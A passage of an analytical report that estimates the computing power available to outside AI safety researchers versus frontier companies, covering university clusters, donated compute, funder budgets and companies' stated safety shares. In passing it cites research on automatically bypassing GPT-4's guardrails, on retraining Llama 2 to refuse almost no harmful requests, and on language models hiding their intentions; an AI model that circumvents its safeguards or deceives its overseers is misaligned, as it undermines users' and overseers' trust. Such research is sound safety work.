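| Texas A&M | Under way in mid-2025 | 760 of the H100's generation | about 760 |
| Harvard, Kempner Institute | Expansion due spring 2026 | 1,144 of four types | about 900 |

Together they come to about 2,900 H100e, roughly half of Isambard-AI.

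Stanford publishes unusually complete rules for using its computing clusters. The smaller HAI cluster, which serves researchers affiliated with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), limits each person to 8 GPUs and each team to 16, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. Jobs in its main queue can last up to three days. Marlowe is open to research groups across the university and has 31 servers with eight H100s each, according to Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe*. Its ordinary project queue allows 128 GPUs for two days, according to Stanford HAI's *SLURM on Marlowe*, and a separate "hero" queue allows the whole machine for 30 days. Large projects have to book a slot. The first hero run began in May 2026 and used 192 GPUs.

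The Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, offers the largest block of linked chips here. John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, reports that one project can reserve almost 400 H200s while everyone else keeps working on the remaining GPUs. The whole cluster is worth about 900 H100e, but this figure has to be inferred because the earlier conversion table lacks the cluster's 192 RTX PRO 6000 cards. Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* gives a peak of 1.8 exaFLOPS at 16 bits, which is about 1,800 H100e at the H100's dense speed. The A100s, H100s and H200s account for only about 850 of that, so each RTX card would have to be worth five H100s, twice as much as a Blackwell GPU in a GB200. The 1.8 exaFLOPS must therefore include the doubling for sparsity, at least for most of the chips.

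Empire AI is a consortium of New York universities and research institutes. RPI's *Empire AI* lists the chips in its Alpha machine, and UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta* reports that Alpha's successor, Beta, has 288 GPUs. UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026) reports an elevenfold increase in training capacity over Alpha, but the increase measured in H100e is a factor of 3.8. Better memory and networking may explain part of the difference, and so may comparing the two machines at lower precision. The Kempner cluster is larger than Beta when measured in H100e, although New York's governor called Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country.

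More than 300 projects were already waiting for Beta when it opened. If it ran all year and they shared it equally, each would get the equivalent of about 2.4 H100s. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information* says that the last round drew many more proposals than the system could support, that every job on Beta must request at least four GPUs, and that outside collaborators may not use the machines. Many safety researchers therefore have no access. Someone at an independent charity would need a university post to apply, and Marlowe gives time only to Stanford faculty and their groups.

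An ordinary campus buys far fewer chips. The University of Pittsburgh's computing centre bought 104 RTX PRO 6000 cards and 16 H200s in its 2026 financial year, according to its *CRCD FY2026 Annual Report*. If each RTX card is worth about 0.3 H100e, as the Kempner figures imply, the total is probably around 50 H100e. The centre warns that the year's new equipment would cost more than twice as much today.

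Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* that computing power at leading American universities grows by about 18 percent a year, against 78 percent in industry. The Kempner cluster has grown faster than the university rate, by a third a year, from about 430 H100e after Kempner Institute (2023) announced the purchase of 384 H100s to about 900. The starting figure assumes that the cluster's 144 A100s were already there. The 78 percent is far below OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth, partly because Shu and colleagues' industrial category also includes supercomputers at aerospace, energy and drug companies.

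### One group's year on Marlowe

Stanford HAI's *Apply for access to Marlowe* limits medium-sized projects to 10,000 GPU-hours per cycle of about 12 weeks. A Stanford safety group that won the maximum four times in a year could use 40,000 GPU-hours.

1. Four cycles of 10,000 hours make 40,000 GPU-hours. Marlowe's chips are H100s, so this is also 40,000 H100-hours.
2. Dividing by 8,760 gives 4.6 H100s running all year.
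3. Marlowe can supply at most 248 × 8,760, or about 2.17 million GPU-hours a year, so the group has 1.8 percent of the machine.
4. At Stanford's subsidised rate of $0.30 an hour, the year costs $12,000. The same hours would cost $94,000 at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35.

Dividing the GPU-hours by the size of a company's fleet in H100e gives the time the fleet needs to supply the same amount. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, so its fleet would need 40,000 ÷ 1,740,000 hours, or 83 seconds. The 90 percent interval for the fleet's size puts the time between 66 and 115 seconds. SpaceXAI, with the smallest fleet of the five, would need just under four minutes. Counting only the half of OpenAI's compute that did not serve customers doubles its time to about 166 seconds.

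These times assume that every company chip is running. If OpenAI's chips were in use about three-quarters of the time, the 83 seconds would become about 110. Marlowe's usage is roughly at that level. Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates* reports 3 million GPU-hours delivered in the 22 months to August 2026, which is 74 percent of the maximum. The comparison also covers only the amount of arithmetic. A company could not finish the group's year of experiments in 83 seconds, because many of them depend on the results of earlier ones.

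Most groups get less than the limit. Marlowe had supported about 200 research groups by November 2026. Dividing the GPU-hours it actually delivers equally among them would give each about 8,000 a year, slightly less than one H100 running continuously would provide. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply the same amount in 17 seconds.

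## Counting compute paid for by philanthropy and company donations

Marlowe and Empire AI exclude most people outside the universities that own them, and safety projects must compete with every other kind of science in the public programmes. Charities and companies fill some of the gap. Their support is hard to count because it comes as chips, as credits at prices the donor sets, and mostly as money that the recipient may not spend on computing. An analyst can convert gifts of compute directly. For gifts of money, the best available method is to set an upper limit from the funders' budgets and estimate what share buys GPU time.

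### Compute reserved for safety work

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs the best-known cluster that only safety researchers may use. CAIS says it has 256 A100 GPUs and a dedicated support team. That is about 81 H100e, or at most 707,000 H100-hours a year. Renting that much compute at the March 2026 contract price would cost about $1.7 million.

The figure of 256 GPUs may be out of date. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* traces it to an archived web page from March 2023, and a copy of the centre's page from May 2026 lists 80 GPUs. If the cluster has shrunk to 80 A100s, it provides only 25 H100e. But the 80 could be a mix-up with memory size, because the application form that CAIS used for the cluster describes 256 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Until CAIS confirms the size, an estimate for 2026 should show both GPU counts.

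CAIS no longer takes applications for its cluster through the form, which was meant primarily for professors because capacity was limited. Researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, can still request access by email. Schmidt Sciences has named 48 projects with these grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated digest of the field's donors.

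CAIS names 16 professors as examples of its users, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. If those 16 groups had shared all 256 GPUs equally, each would have had 16 A100s, or about five H100e. That is slightly more than a Stanford group gets from a full year of maximum awards on Marlowe.

The centre credits the cluster with about 50 papers. One describes an automatic way to get past the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models. Another presents a simple lie detector for language models, which asks a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie. A third describes retraining Meta's Llama 2 model for only a few hundred dollars, after which it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. Some of this work would probably have been done on other machines without the cluster, so the list doesn't show how much research the cluster added.

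Hofvarpnir Studios is an earlier example. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, the charity now called Coefficient Giving, granted about $1.4 million over three years for Hofvarpnir and for computing at Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a server with eight A100s at a little under $200,000. At that price, $1.4 million would have bought seven servers, or 56 GPUs (about 18 H100e), if none of it paid for electricity or staff.

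Charities can build much larger clusters than the CAIS cluster. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative offers time on 1,024 H100s, and each project must use at least 96 of them, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. That cluster, which is for biology, has nearly 13 times the capacity of the CAIS cluster at its full size.

### Amazon's credits and Nvidia's pledge

The largest gifts of compute for safety since 2025 have come from companies. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists over £15 million in funding and up to £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud, but doesn't specify whether the first figure includes the credits.

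At £1.80 an hour, the £5 million in credits would run about 320 H100s for a year. The five-year Amazon reservation that Khandelwal and colleagues priced works out at $5.90 per H100e-hour, and at that price the credits would run about 130. That price is from 2024, so 130 may be too low.

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If those 60 projects shared the credits equally, each could run between two and five H100s for a year. Many need far less compute. For example, one group of economists is doing mostly theoretical work on the incentives and rules that could keep an AI system under control. But a group at Stanford is testing a new training method, which requires training models "at meaningful scale".

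In February 2026 AISI expected to open a second round that summer. According to *The Alignment Project*, AISI now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The £5 million should therefore be counted once, over the period in which the 60 projects use it, rather than as an annual supply.

Nvidia's pledge of October 2026 is much larger, at $50 million a year for research on the safety of AI agents. The News International lists the main recipients as the BOLD laboratory led by Oxford, the SOFAIR project led by University College London, and Imperial College London. Trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) also describes the pledge as support for AISI. At $2.35 an hour, $50 million would pay for about 2,400 H100s for a year. At the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google is paying SpaceX for recent chips, it would pay for about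 1,300 H100-equivalents.

| Gift | Size | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|
| Hofvarpnir and Berkeley, 2022 | $1.4 million over three years | about 18 |
| CAIS cluster | 80 or 256 A100s | 25 or 81 |
| Amazon credits, Alignment Project | up to £5 million, once | 130 to 320, if used within a year |
| Nvidia pledge | $50 million a year for five years | 1,300 to 2,400 |

If Nvidia fulfils its pledge, British safety researchers alone will have about as much compute as the American and British public programmes together supply to AI research of all kinds. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reported that Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit. Nvidia set the $250 million value itself and will supply the compute through cloud companies in its partner network. Because chips count only from the day researchers can use them,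 the pledge adds little or nothing to the 2026 total.

### Chips, cloud credits and model credits

A donor can help a researcher compute in three ways, and a dollar buys different things in each.

A charity that owns GPUs has paid for them in advance, so any hour they sit idle is wasted. In exchange, its researchers can load any model whose parameters are public, record what happens inside it and retrain it. Owning GPUs is also cheap if they stay busy, as with Isambard-AI. However, the hardware becomes outdated. The A100s at CAIS were a generation behind by 2023, and it takes about eight of them to match one of the newest Blackwell GPUs.

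Cloud credits let researchers run the same experiments on rented GPUs. Researchers can also use them to rent 100 GPUs for a weekend, which a small cluster cannot offer. Donating credits appeals to cloud companies with spare chips because they give up much less than the credits' face value.

Model credits pay for queries to a company's private models, which outside clusters can't run. Analysts can't convert the credits into GPU-hours because the price of a query includes the developer's profit and the cost of building the model.

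Anthropic's standard credit for safety researchers was $1,000. Suppose one attempt at a hacking task uses 2 million tokens at $5 per million (both figures are invented). Each attempt costs $10, so the credit pays for 100 attempts. If the model succeeds in about half of them, the researcher can estimate its success rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Testing five models on 20 tasks each with the same precision would cost $100,000.

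Anthropic is much more generous to people in its own programme. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that each fellow gets about $15,000 of compute a month for four months, along with a stipend of $3,850 a week. If the whole compute budget paid for H100s at $2.35 an hour, a fellow could keep nearly nine running, about seven times the capacity that the typical language-processing paper used in 2025. Fellows are a borderline case of external safety research, because Anthropic's own researchers mentor them. The programme's total compute can't be calculated without the number of fellows.

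### An upper limit from budgets

Most charitable support for safety research comes as money. Manifund estimates what each of the field's main donors expects to give in 2026 and marks many of the figures as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million |
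| Macroscopic | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $53 million |
| Total | $1.85 billion |

The same donors gave roughly $570 million in 2025, so expected giving has more than tripled in a year. If donors spent all $1.85 billion on GPU time at $2.35 an hour, they could buy 788 million H100-hours, enough to run about 90,000 H100s all year. This is an upper limit, since donations must also pay the people who run the experiments.

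Three features of the budget figures make even this limit too high.

The total counts some dollars twice. Lightcone Commons, which pools donations and has expert evaluators recommend grants, has money from the closing Long-Term Future Fund, which also seeded the Transformative AI Fund, one of the five smaller funders. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, which has its own row. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, another small funder, $25.6 million over three years. Manifund judges that the overlaps don't change the overall picture, which seems right, because removing Lightcone, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund would lower the total by less than 4 percent.

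Coefficient's $1 billion matters far more, because it covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The AI portion has to be estimated from separate sources. Coefficient's public database lists $240.6 million from its main AI fund in 2026 so far, and Manifund identifies three large AI grants missing from it: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. (The $36 million that Stan reported for Redwood is probably one year of the same grant.) These add up to about $480 million. Using that instead of the $1 billion lowers the total for all funders to about $1.33 billion. The true total is probably between this and the original one, because the year was not over and the database lags.

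Commitments also exceed spending. Manifund cites a report that the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million. The $250 million in the table is an estimate based on at least $130 million of grants for "AI resilience" that the Foundation was finalising in June and had not listed by November. Resilience includes AI's effects on young people and defences against biological attack, so some of those grants will be unrelated to studying models.

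### How much of the money buys compute

No large funder publishes the share of its grants spent on compute, but a few grant descriptions give separate amounts for people and compute.

The Anthropic fellowship is the clearest example. Its stipend of $3,850 a week is about $16,700 a month, so compute makes up 47 percent of what Anthropic gives a fellow directly. This is probably about as high as the share gets, because the programme exists for hands-on experiments and the calculation leaves out the mentors, offices and administration that a charity would have to pay for.

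The share is lower for the Alignment Project. If Amazon's £5 million in credits was part of the original £15 million, credits made up a third of the fund. If it came on top of the £27 million that AISI eventually raised, they made up about 16 percent of the total. The share could be higher than either figure, because grantees may spend some of their cash on GPUs and AISI now offers model credits too. It could also be lower, because the £5 million was a maximum.

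Many grants buy no compute. BlueDot had given $9.15 million by November 2026, and $5.65 million of it paid for people to change careers. Its 1,181 "rapid grants" averaged about $3,000, and it invites applications for events and travel. One of Coefficient's open calls is for training courses, events, media and shared offices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants to support liability laws and speed limits for AI, which is work for lawyers and campaigners.

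Even projects that study models can be cheap to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that received more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, a pool set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. One project compares how well people defend computer networks with and without AI tools, and its main cost is presumably the people.

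A reasonable estimate therefore needs both the share of all giving that supports experiments on models and the share of those grants that buys compute. The Alignment Project suggests 16 to 33 percent for the second share. The first is a guess, but a quarter to a half seems plausible given how much goes to policy, training and biosecurity. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives a range of about 4 to 17 percent of all giving.

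| Share of the $1.85 billion spent on compute | Money | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (upper limit) | $1.85 billion | 90,000 |
| 17 percent | $309 million | 15,000 |
| 10 percent | $185 million | 9,000 |
| 4 percent | $74 million | 3,600 |

With the smaller $1.33 billion total, the last row drops to about 2,600.

The fellowship provides a check on these numbers. A researcher who received $15,000 of compute a month would use $180,000 a year, so $185 million would support about 1,000 people. The typical academic project uses four GPUs, so it is doubtful that 1,000 people outside the companies run experiments that large. Slow payments and higher prices also suggest a lower total. A fair working range for 2026 is 3,000 to 9,000 H100s, and the lower half is more plausible.

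Adding this estimate to the full table of gifts above could count some money twice, because some of the same donors fund both. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, back the Alignment Project. Only compute that a company gives in kind, such as Nvidia's or Amazon's, is clearly separate from the charities' budgets. The same gift may also be listed in two currencies. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant for outside alignment research is almost certainly the £5.6 million that AISI lists as OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

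### When the donor is also the subject

Several of these gifts come from the companies that safety researchers are supposed to check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all back the Alignment Project. Four companies that build or sell frontier models funded the AI Safety Fund, which exists partly to pay for independent evaluation of those models.

Researchers who rely on donated compute may avoid conclusions that annoy their suppliers, but this is hard to observe from outside because a study that nobody proposed leaves no record. Donors' control over the terms of access is easier to see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access for evaluating safety, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) found that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Donors can also stop giving.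 The AI Safety Fund announced no grants in 2026, and Manifund believes the fund is winding down.

OpenAI's reply is that no single organisation can solve these problems, which is also the reason it gave for its $7.5 million grant. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research there, repeated this when the company joined the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The argument has some merit. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, while AISI ran the selection, with outside experts reviewing the full proposals. When a government body runs the selection for a pooled fund, any one donor would find it difficult to punish a grantee. Also, only the companies can give access to their private models, so refusing their help would mean not testing those models at all.

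The form of the gift probably matters more than the donor's motives. With model credits, the company under study sees every question, can change or withdraw the model during an experiment, and decides whether to renew the credits. Cloud credits from a company that doesn't build the model carry less risk, although Amazon is a major supplier to Anthropic and so not entirely neutral. Chips that a charity already owns carry the least risk. For example, OpenAI had no say over the CAIS cluster that researchers used to defeat GPT-4's guardrails.

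Some funders have rules to limit conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient, which invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its policy grants don't affect its wealth. But a charity can follow such rules and still depend on the industry. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder in Manifund's table, owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to Stan, the next wave of money for AI safety depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. If so, much of the future budget for outside safety research, including its compute, will rise and fall with the share prices of the companies it studies.

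## Finding the share spent on safety research

Few of the chips counted so far run safety experiments. The American and British programmes supply 1,000 to 3,000 H100s running all year, mostly to other kinds of science, and the frontier developers use most of their 6.1 million H100e to serve customers and build stronger models. Comparing safety research on the two sides requires multiplying each total by the share that goes to safety. Published project lists make that possible for some public programmes. For the companies, the only evidence is a few of their own statements and some reporting on one of those statements.

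### Sorting NAIRR's project list

NAIRR is the best place to start, because the pilot was meant to support safety work. CSET describes its purpose as helping AI research in general and research on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in particular. Under the rules in NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, the programme posts the title, abstract and lead researcher of every supported project on its website. The estimate then takes four steps:

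1. Copy each project's title, abstract, machine and award. NAIRR expects most projects to finish within six months, so a single copy of the list may miss many of a year's awards.
2. Decide from the abstract whether each project is safety research, once under a strict definition and once under a loose one.
3. Convert every award to H100-hours, checking whether the machine counts GPU-hours or node-hours.
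4. Divide the safety hours by the total and report both results.

A strict definition of safety research could include only projects whose main question is how an AI system might cause serious harm or how to prevent that. A loose one would add anything about privacy, fairness, reliability or robustness. The difference matters because "trustworthy" is a popular word in proposals to NAIRR, which was set up to fund trustworthy AI. One NAIRR project described by Argonne, a US national laboratory, is titled "Developing Trustworthy, Robust AI Models for Science Using Privacy Preserving Federated Learning". It studies how laboratories can train a model together without sharing sensitive data, so it would count only under the loose definition.

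Titles alone can also make projects look more like safety research than they are. AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* lists projects that work with IBM, including one called "CLEARBOX: Interpreting and Improving Multimodal LLMs". (Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text.) The title suggests interpretability, a field in which many safety researchers work. But the summary in Red Hat's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* lists more robust models as an aim, so someone using a strict definition of safety research could reasonably exclude the project. Another project on the list, about making AI agents more reliable, has the same problem. Two people should classify the projects separately and publish the cases on which they disagree.

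The table applies the method to five invented projects.

| Project | Award | H100-hours | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models hide their intentions? | 5,000 A100 GPU-hours | 1,600 | yes | yes |
| Private training on hospital records | 10,000 A100 GPU-hours | 3,200 | no | yes |
| Deepfake detection | 10,000 V100 GPU-hours | 1,300 | no | yes |
| Protein design | 100,000 V100 GPU-hours | 13,000 | no | no |
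| Permafrost mapping | 1,000 node-hours, four A100s per node | 1,300 | no | no |

Safety research accounts for 8 percent of the compute under the strict definition and 30 percent under the loose one. Counting projects instead of hours would have given 20 and 60 percent, because the protein project used more compute than the other four combined.

The same thing could easily happen with the real list. In NAIRR's first round, 27 projects received time on NSF-supported machines and eight on machines supported by the US Department of Energy (DOE), according to DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The DOE resources included Summit, which accepted only very large projects. One safety project on Summit could have used more computing time than dozens of projects elsewhere.

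There seems to be no published count of NAIRR's safety projects or their hours. CSET did not break its total down by subject. DOE lists language model safety among the first round's topics, and NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions AI safety and deepfake detection alongside medical diagnosis and permafrost. NSF also describes an award of 5,000 hours to David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, for modelling how proteins interact. If those were GPU-hours on A100s, one H100 could do the same work in under ten weeks.

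Any share is a guess until someone does the sorting. If safety research received 2 percent of the public machines' 2024 awards under the strict definition and 10 percent under the loose one, it would have had the equivalent of 2 to 13 H100s running all year. Adding the donated compute makes the range 3 to 110.

### AIRR and the UK AI Security Institute

According to DSIT's roadmap, the British programme splits its capacity into a general track for short projects, a track for scientific missions such as fusion and medicine, and dedicated time for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. The share spent on safety research therefore has to be estimated separately for each of the three.

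Safety projects can apply to the general track, but the calls for larger awards have mostly had other priorities. Neither the AI Open Access call nor an earlier UK government call for university and public-sector researchers listed safety. The earlier call covered fundamental AI research (especially robots and other embodied AI), biosciences, materials, and defence and national security, so a study of AI-assisted hacking might have qualified under the last heading. A safety share of 1 to 5 percent of the two large calls seems plausible, which would be 9 to 90 H100s running all year.

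AISI probably uses far more than that. It says it has "priority access" to over £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the UK's exascale supercomputing programme. That figure is the value of the machines, not AISI's computing budget. Other people also use them, and priority access means that AISI's work goes first when the machines are busy.

Much of the £1.5 billion must be for machines that aren't part of AIRR today, probably including the planned Edinburgh supercomputer. Isambard-AI costs a little over £300 million to build and run for its whole life, so £1.5 billion would pay for about five such machines, or 27,000 H100e. AIRR has only 7,000 to 8,500.

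AISI already had priority, and DSIT's July 2025 roadmap went further by guaranteeing it "sustained capacity" for testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and analysing their risks. AISI decides how to divide that capacity among its projects. Neither DSIT nor AISI appears to have published how much AISI has used since, so nobody outside government can check whether the guarantee has changed anything.

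It is still possible to put two rough limits on AISI's computing power. The two large academic calls could use at most a third of Isambard-AI in a year, which leaves about 3,600 chips for AISI and everyone else, including start-ups and small projects. AISI's entire budget of £66 million a year would rent about 4,200 H100s at £1.80 an hour, but AISI also has to pay more than 100 technical staff. If AISI gets 5 to 20 percent of Isambard-AI, the equivalent of 270 to 1,090 H100s, it stays well within both limits.

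| Public source | Compute to be divided (H100s running all year) | Assumed safety share | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, with donations | 150 to 1,100 | 2 to 10% | 3 to 110 |
| AIRR's large academic calls | 900 to 1,800 | 1 to 5% | 9 to 90 |
| AISI's time on Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5 to 20% | 270 to 1,090 |
| Total | | | about 280 to 1,290 |

Nobody has measured any of these shares. AISI supplies most of the total in both the low and high estimates, so a single number from DSIT would improve the estimate more than sorting every project in NAIRR and AIRR. Academics and charities can use AISI's computing time only if they work with AISI.

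### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known figure for a company's safety compute is OpenAI's promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the promise and a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of doing this within four years.

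The promise covered 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so it would shrink relative to the company as OpenAI grew. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of that year, and 20 percent of that is 40 megawatts, or roughly 14,000 to 28,000 H100e depending on the mix of A100s and H100s. That would be 2 percent of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI expected to have two years later. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, when the promise's four years end, and 40 megawatts is 0.4 percent of 10 gigawatts. The base could have been larger than 0.2 gigawatts if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

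OpenAI also never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, one person familiar with the team told Fortune (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The figure could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. At 5 percent a year, the team would have had 3,500 to 7,000 H100e.

Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent, however the figure was interpreted. Its allocation in OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company revised every quarter, was much smaller. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and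 Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed only about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned, while another said it had been there from the start. These accounts are fairly strong evidence that the team got much less compute than it expected, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, because the company could have been saving most of the compute for later years.

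OpenAI has since described the promise differently. In a July 2024 letter posted by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked the company what it was doing to dedicate 20 percent of its computing to safety research, and what percentage it was dedicating if not 20. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would keep to the 20 percent over several years. Altman wrote that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

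The original announcement partly supports that reading, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for controlling superintelligent systems, and it described its work on the safety of current models, such as preventing misuse and bias, as additional. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could meet the commitment with work it was already doing.

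Altman's version also left out "secured to date". Twenty percent of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 350,000 H100e, at least 12 times the amount that the 2023 wording implies. The 20 percent figure is therefore ambiguous unless its base is stated.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

More recently, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, according to company figures that Gan cites. Gan also reports that paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute, which leaves at least 62 percent for everything else. If nearly all of the rest was research, safety work would have taken about 4 percent of the company's total compute, close to the 5 percent that Gan assumes.

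Anthropic was probably using more than 600,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025, and 6 percent of 600,000 is 36,000. The number in 2026 would be higher because the company's fleet had grown by roughly half by the middle of the year.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If 62 to 73 percent of that paid for research and 6 percent of that research was on safety, Anthropic spent about $370 to $440 million on safety compute in three months. The earlier estimate for all charitable funders was $74 to $309 million for the whole year.

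Both calculations extrapolate from one week to a much longer period. Anthropic can move chips between uses, and a large safety experiment or training run could make any single week unusual. The company also decided which projects counted as safety. Even so, this is the only recent figure for safety's share at a frontier developer that comes from the company's own operations, and a company inventing a figure to impress people would choose one higher than 6 percent.

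Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. That is more than five times the share Anthropic reported.

### A low, middle and high share

OpenAI's fleet is the best documented for a worked example. It had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 900,000 were not serving customers. For the share used for safety research, the table uses 1 percent as a pessimistic value, Anthropic's 6 percent as a middle value, and the 20 percent from the Superalignment promise as a high value. None of these is an estimate of OpenAI's actual share.

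| Safety share | If it applies to research and development compute | If it applies to all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 H100e | 17,000 H100e |
| 6% | 54,000 H100e | 104,000 H100e |
| 20% | 180,000 H100e | 348,000 H100e |

Even the top row is large compared with the computing power available to outside researchers. All charitable funders together probably pay for 3,000 to 9,000 H100s in 2026, and Nvidia's pledge to British researchers would add 1,300 to 2,400 once it starts. The American and British public programmes supply up to 3,000 for AI research of every kind. The high ends of these three estimates add up to 14,400, which is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's total compute. If the 1 percent applies only to OpenAI's research and development compute, it comes to 9,000 H100e, which equals the most that all the charities together are likely to pay for.

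The result is less clear for the smallest fleet, SpaceXAI's 635,000 H100e. One percent of that is about 6,400 H100e, which is more than the public programmes supply but within the range for charities. The company might also give safety less than 1 percent, since no public information rules that out.

### What only the companies know

A company's safety share depends heavily on what it counts, just as NAIRR's does. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes makes it safer, but also makes it easier to sell. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that some safety methods, such as monitoring what a model is doing, also use compute while the model is working for customers. A company that counted this monitoring could report a higher safety share as it gained customers, without running more safety experiments.

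The share also depends on whether compute is measured in spending, GPU-hours or calculations. Epoch AI warns that spending on compute is a poor guide to the number of calculations, because training runs and research experiments use their chips with different efficiency. A safety team that runs many small jobs could get 6 percent of the GPU-hours but perform much less than 6 percent of the calculations.

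Counting published papers can't replace these numbers, because safety's share of companies' papers is probably far higher than its share of their computing power. Companies tend not to publish research that makes their models stronger, and they have less reason to withhold safety results.

Outsiders would also struggle to verify a company's disclosures. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but adds that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, partly because safety work can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments could require companies to devote a minimum percentage of their compute to safety research, ideally done in the open. Enforcing such a rule would require an agreed definition of safety research.

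The most useful disclosure would give GPU-hours per quarter for each kind of work, with examples of what each category includes, and the number of hours that safety researchers requested but didn't get. The Superalignment team's complaint was largely about refused requests, and a percentage alone doesn't show whether a company's safety researchers have all the chips they want or are repeatedly turned down.

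## Calculating the gap and its change since 2022

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute as Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine. It had about 21,500 times as much as the cluster that the Center for AI Safety lends to safety researchers, which the Center says has 256 A100s. Both ratios compare installed chips. Other comparisons give very different numbers, and the gap has not widened every year.

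### Every source in one table

The last column grades each figure. "High" means the operator has published its chip count. "Medium" means someone converted another published figure, such as power or a place in a ranking. "Low" means a guess has a large effect on the result. The hours are the total if every chip runs all year.

| Source | Date | H100e | H100-hours a year | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
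| OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1.74 million | 15.3 billion | Medium |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2025 | 1.58 million | 13.9 billion | Low |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | 1.19 million | 10.4 billion | Medium |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | End of 2025 | 1.00 million | 8.7 billion | Low |
| SpaceXAI | End of 2025 | 0.64 million | 5.6 billion | High |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 2026 | 22,000 to 27,000 | 193 to 237 million | Medium |
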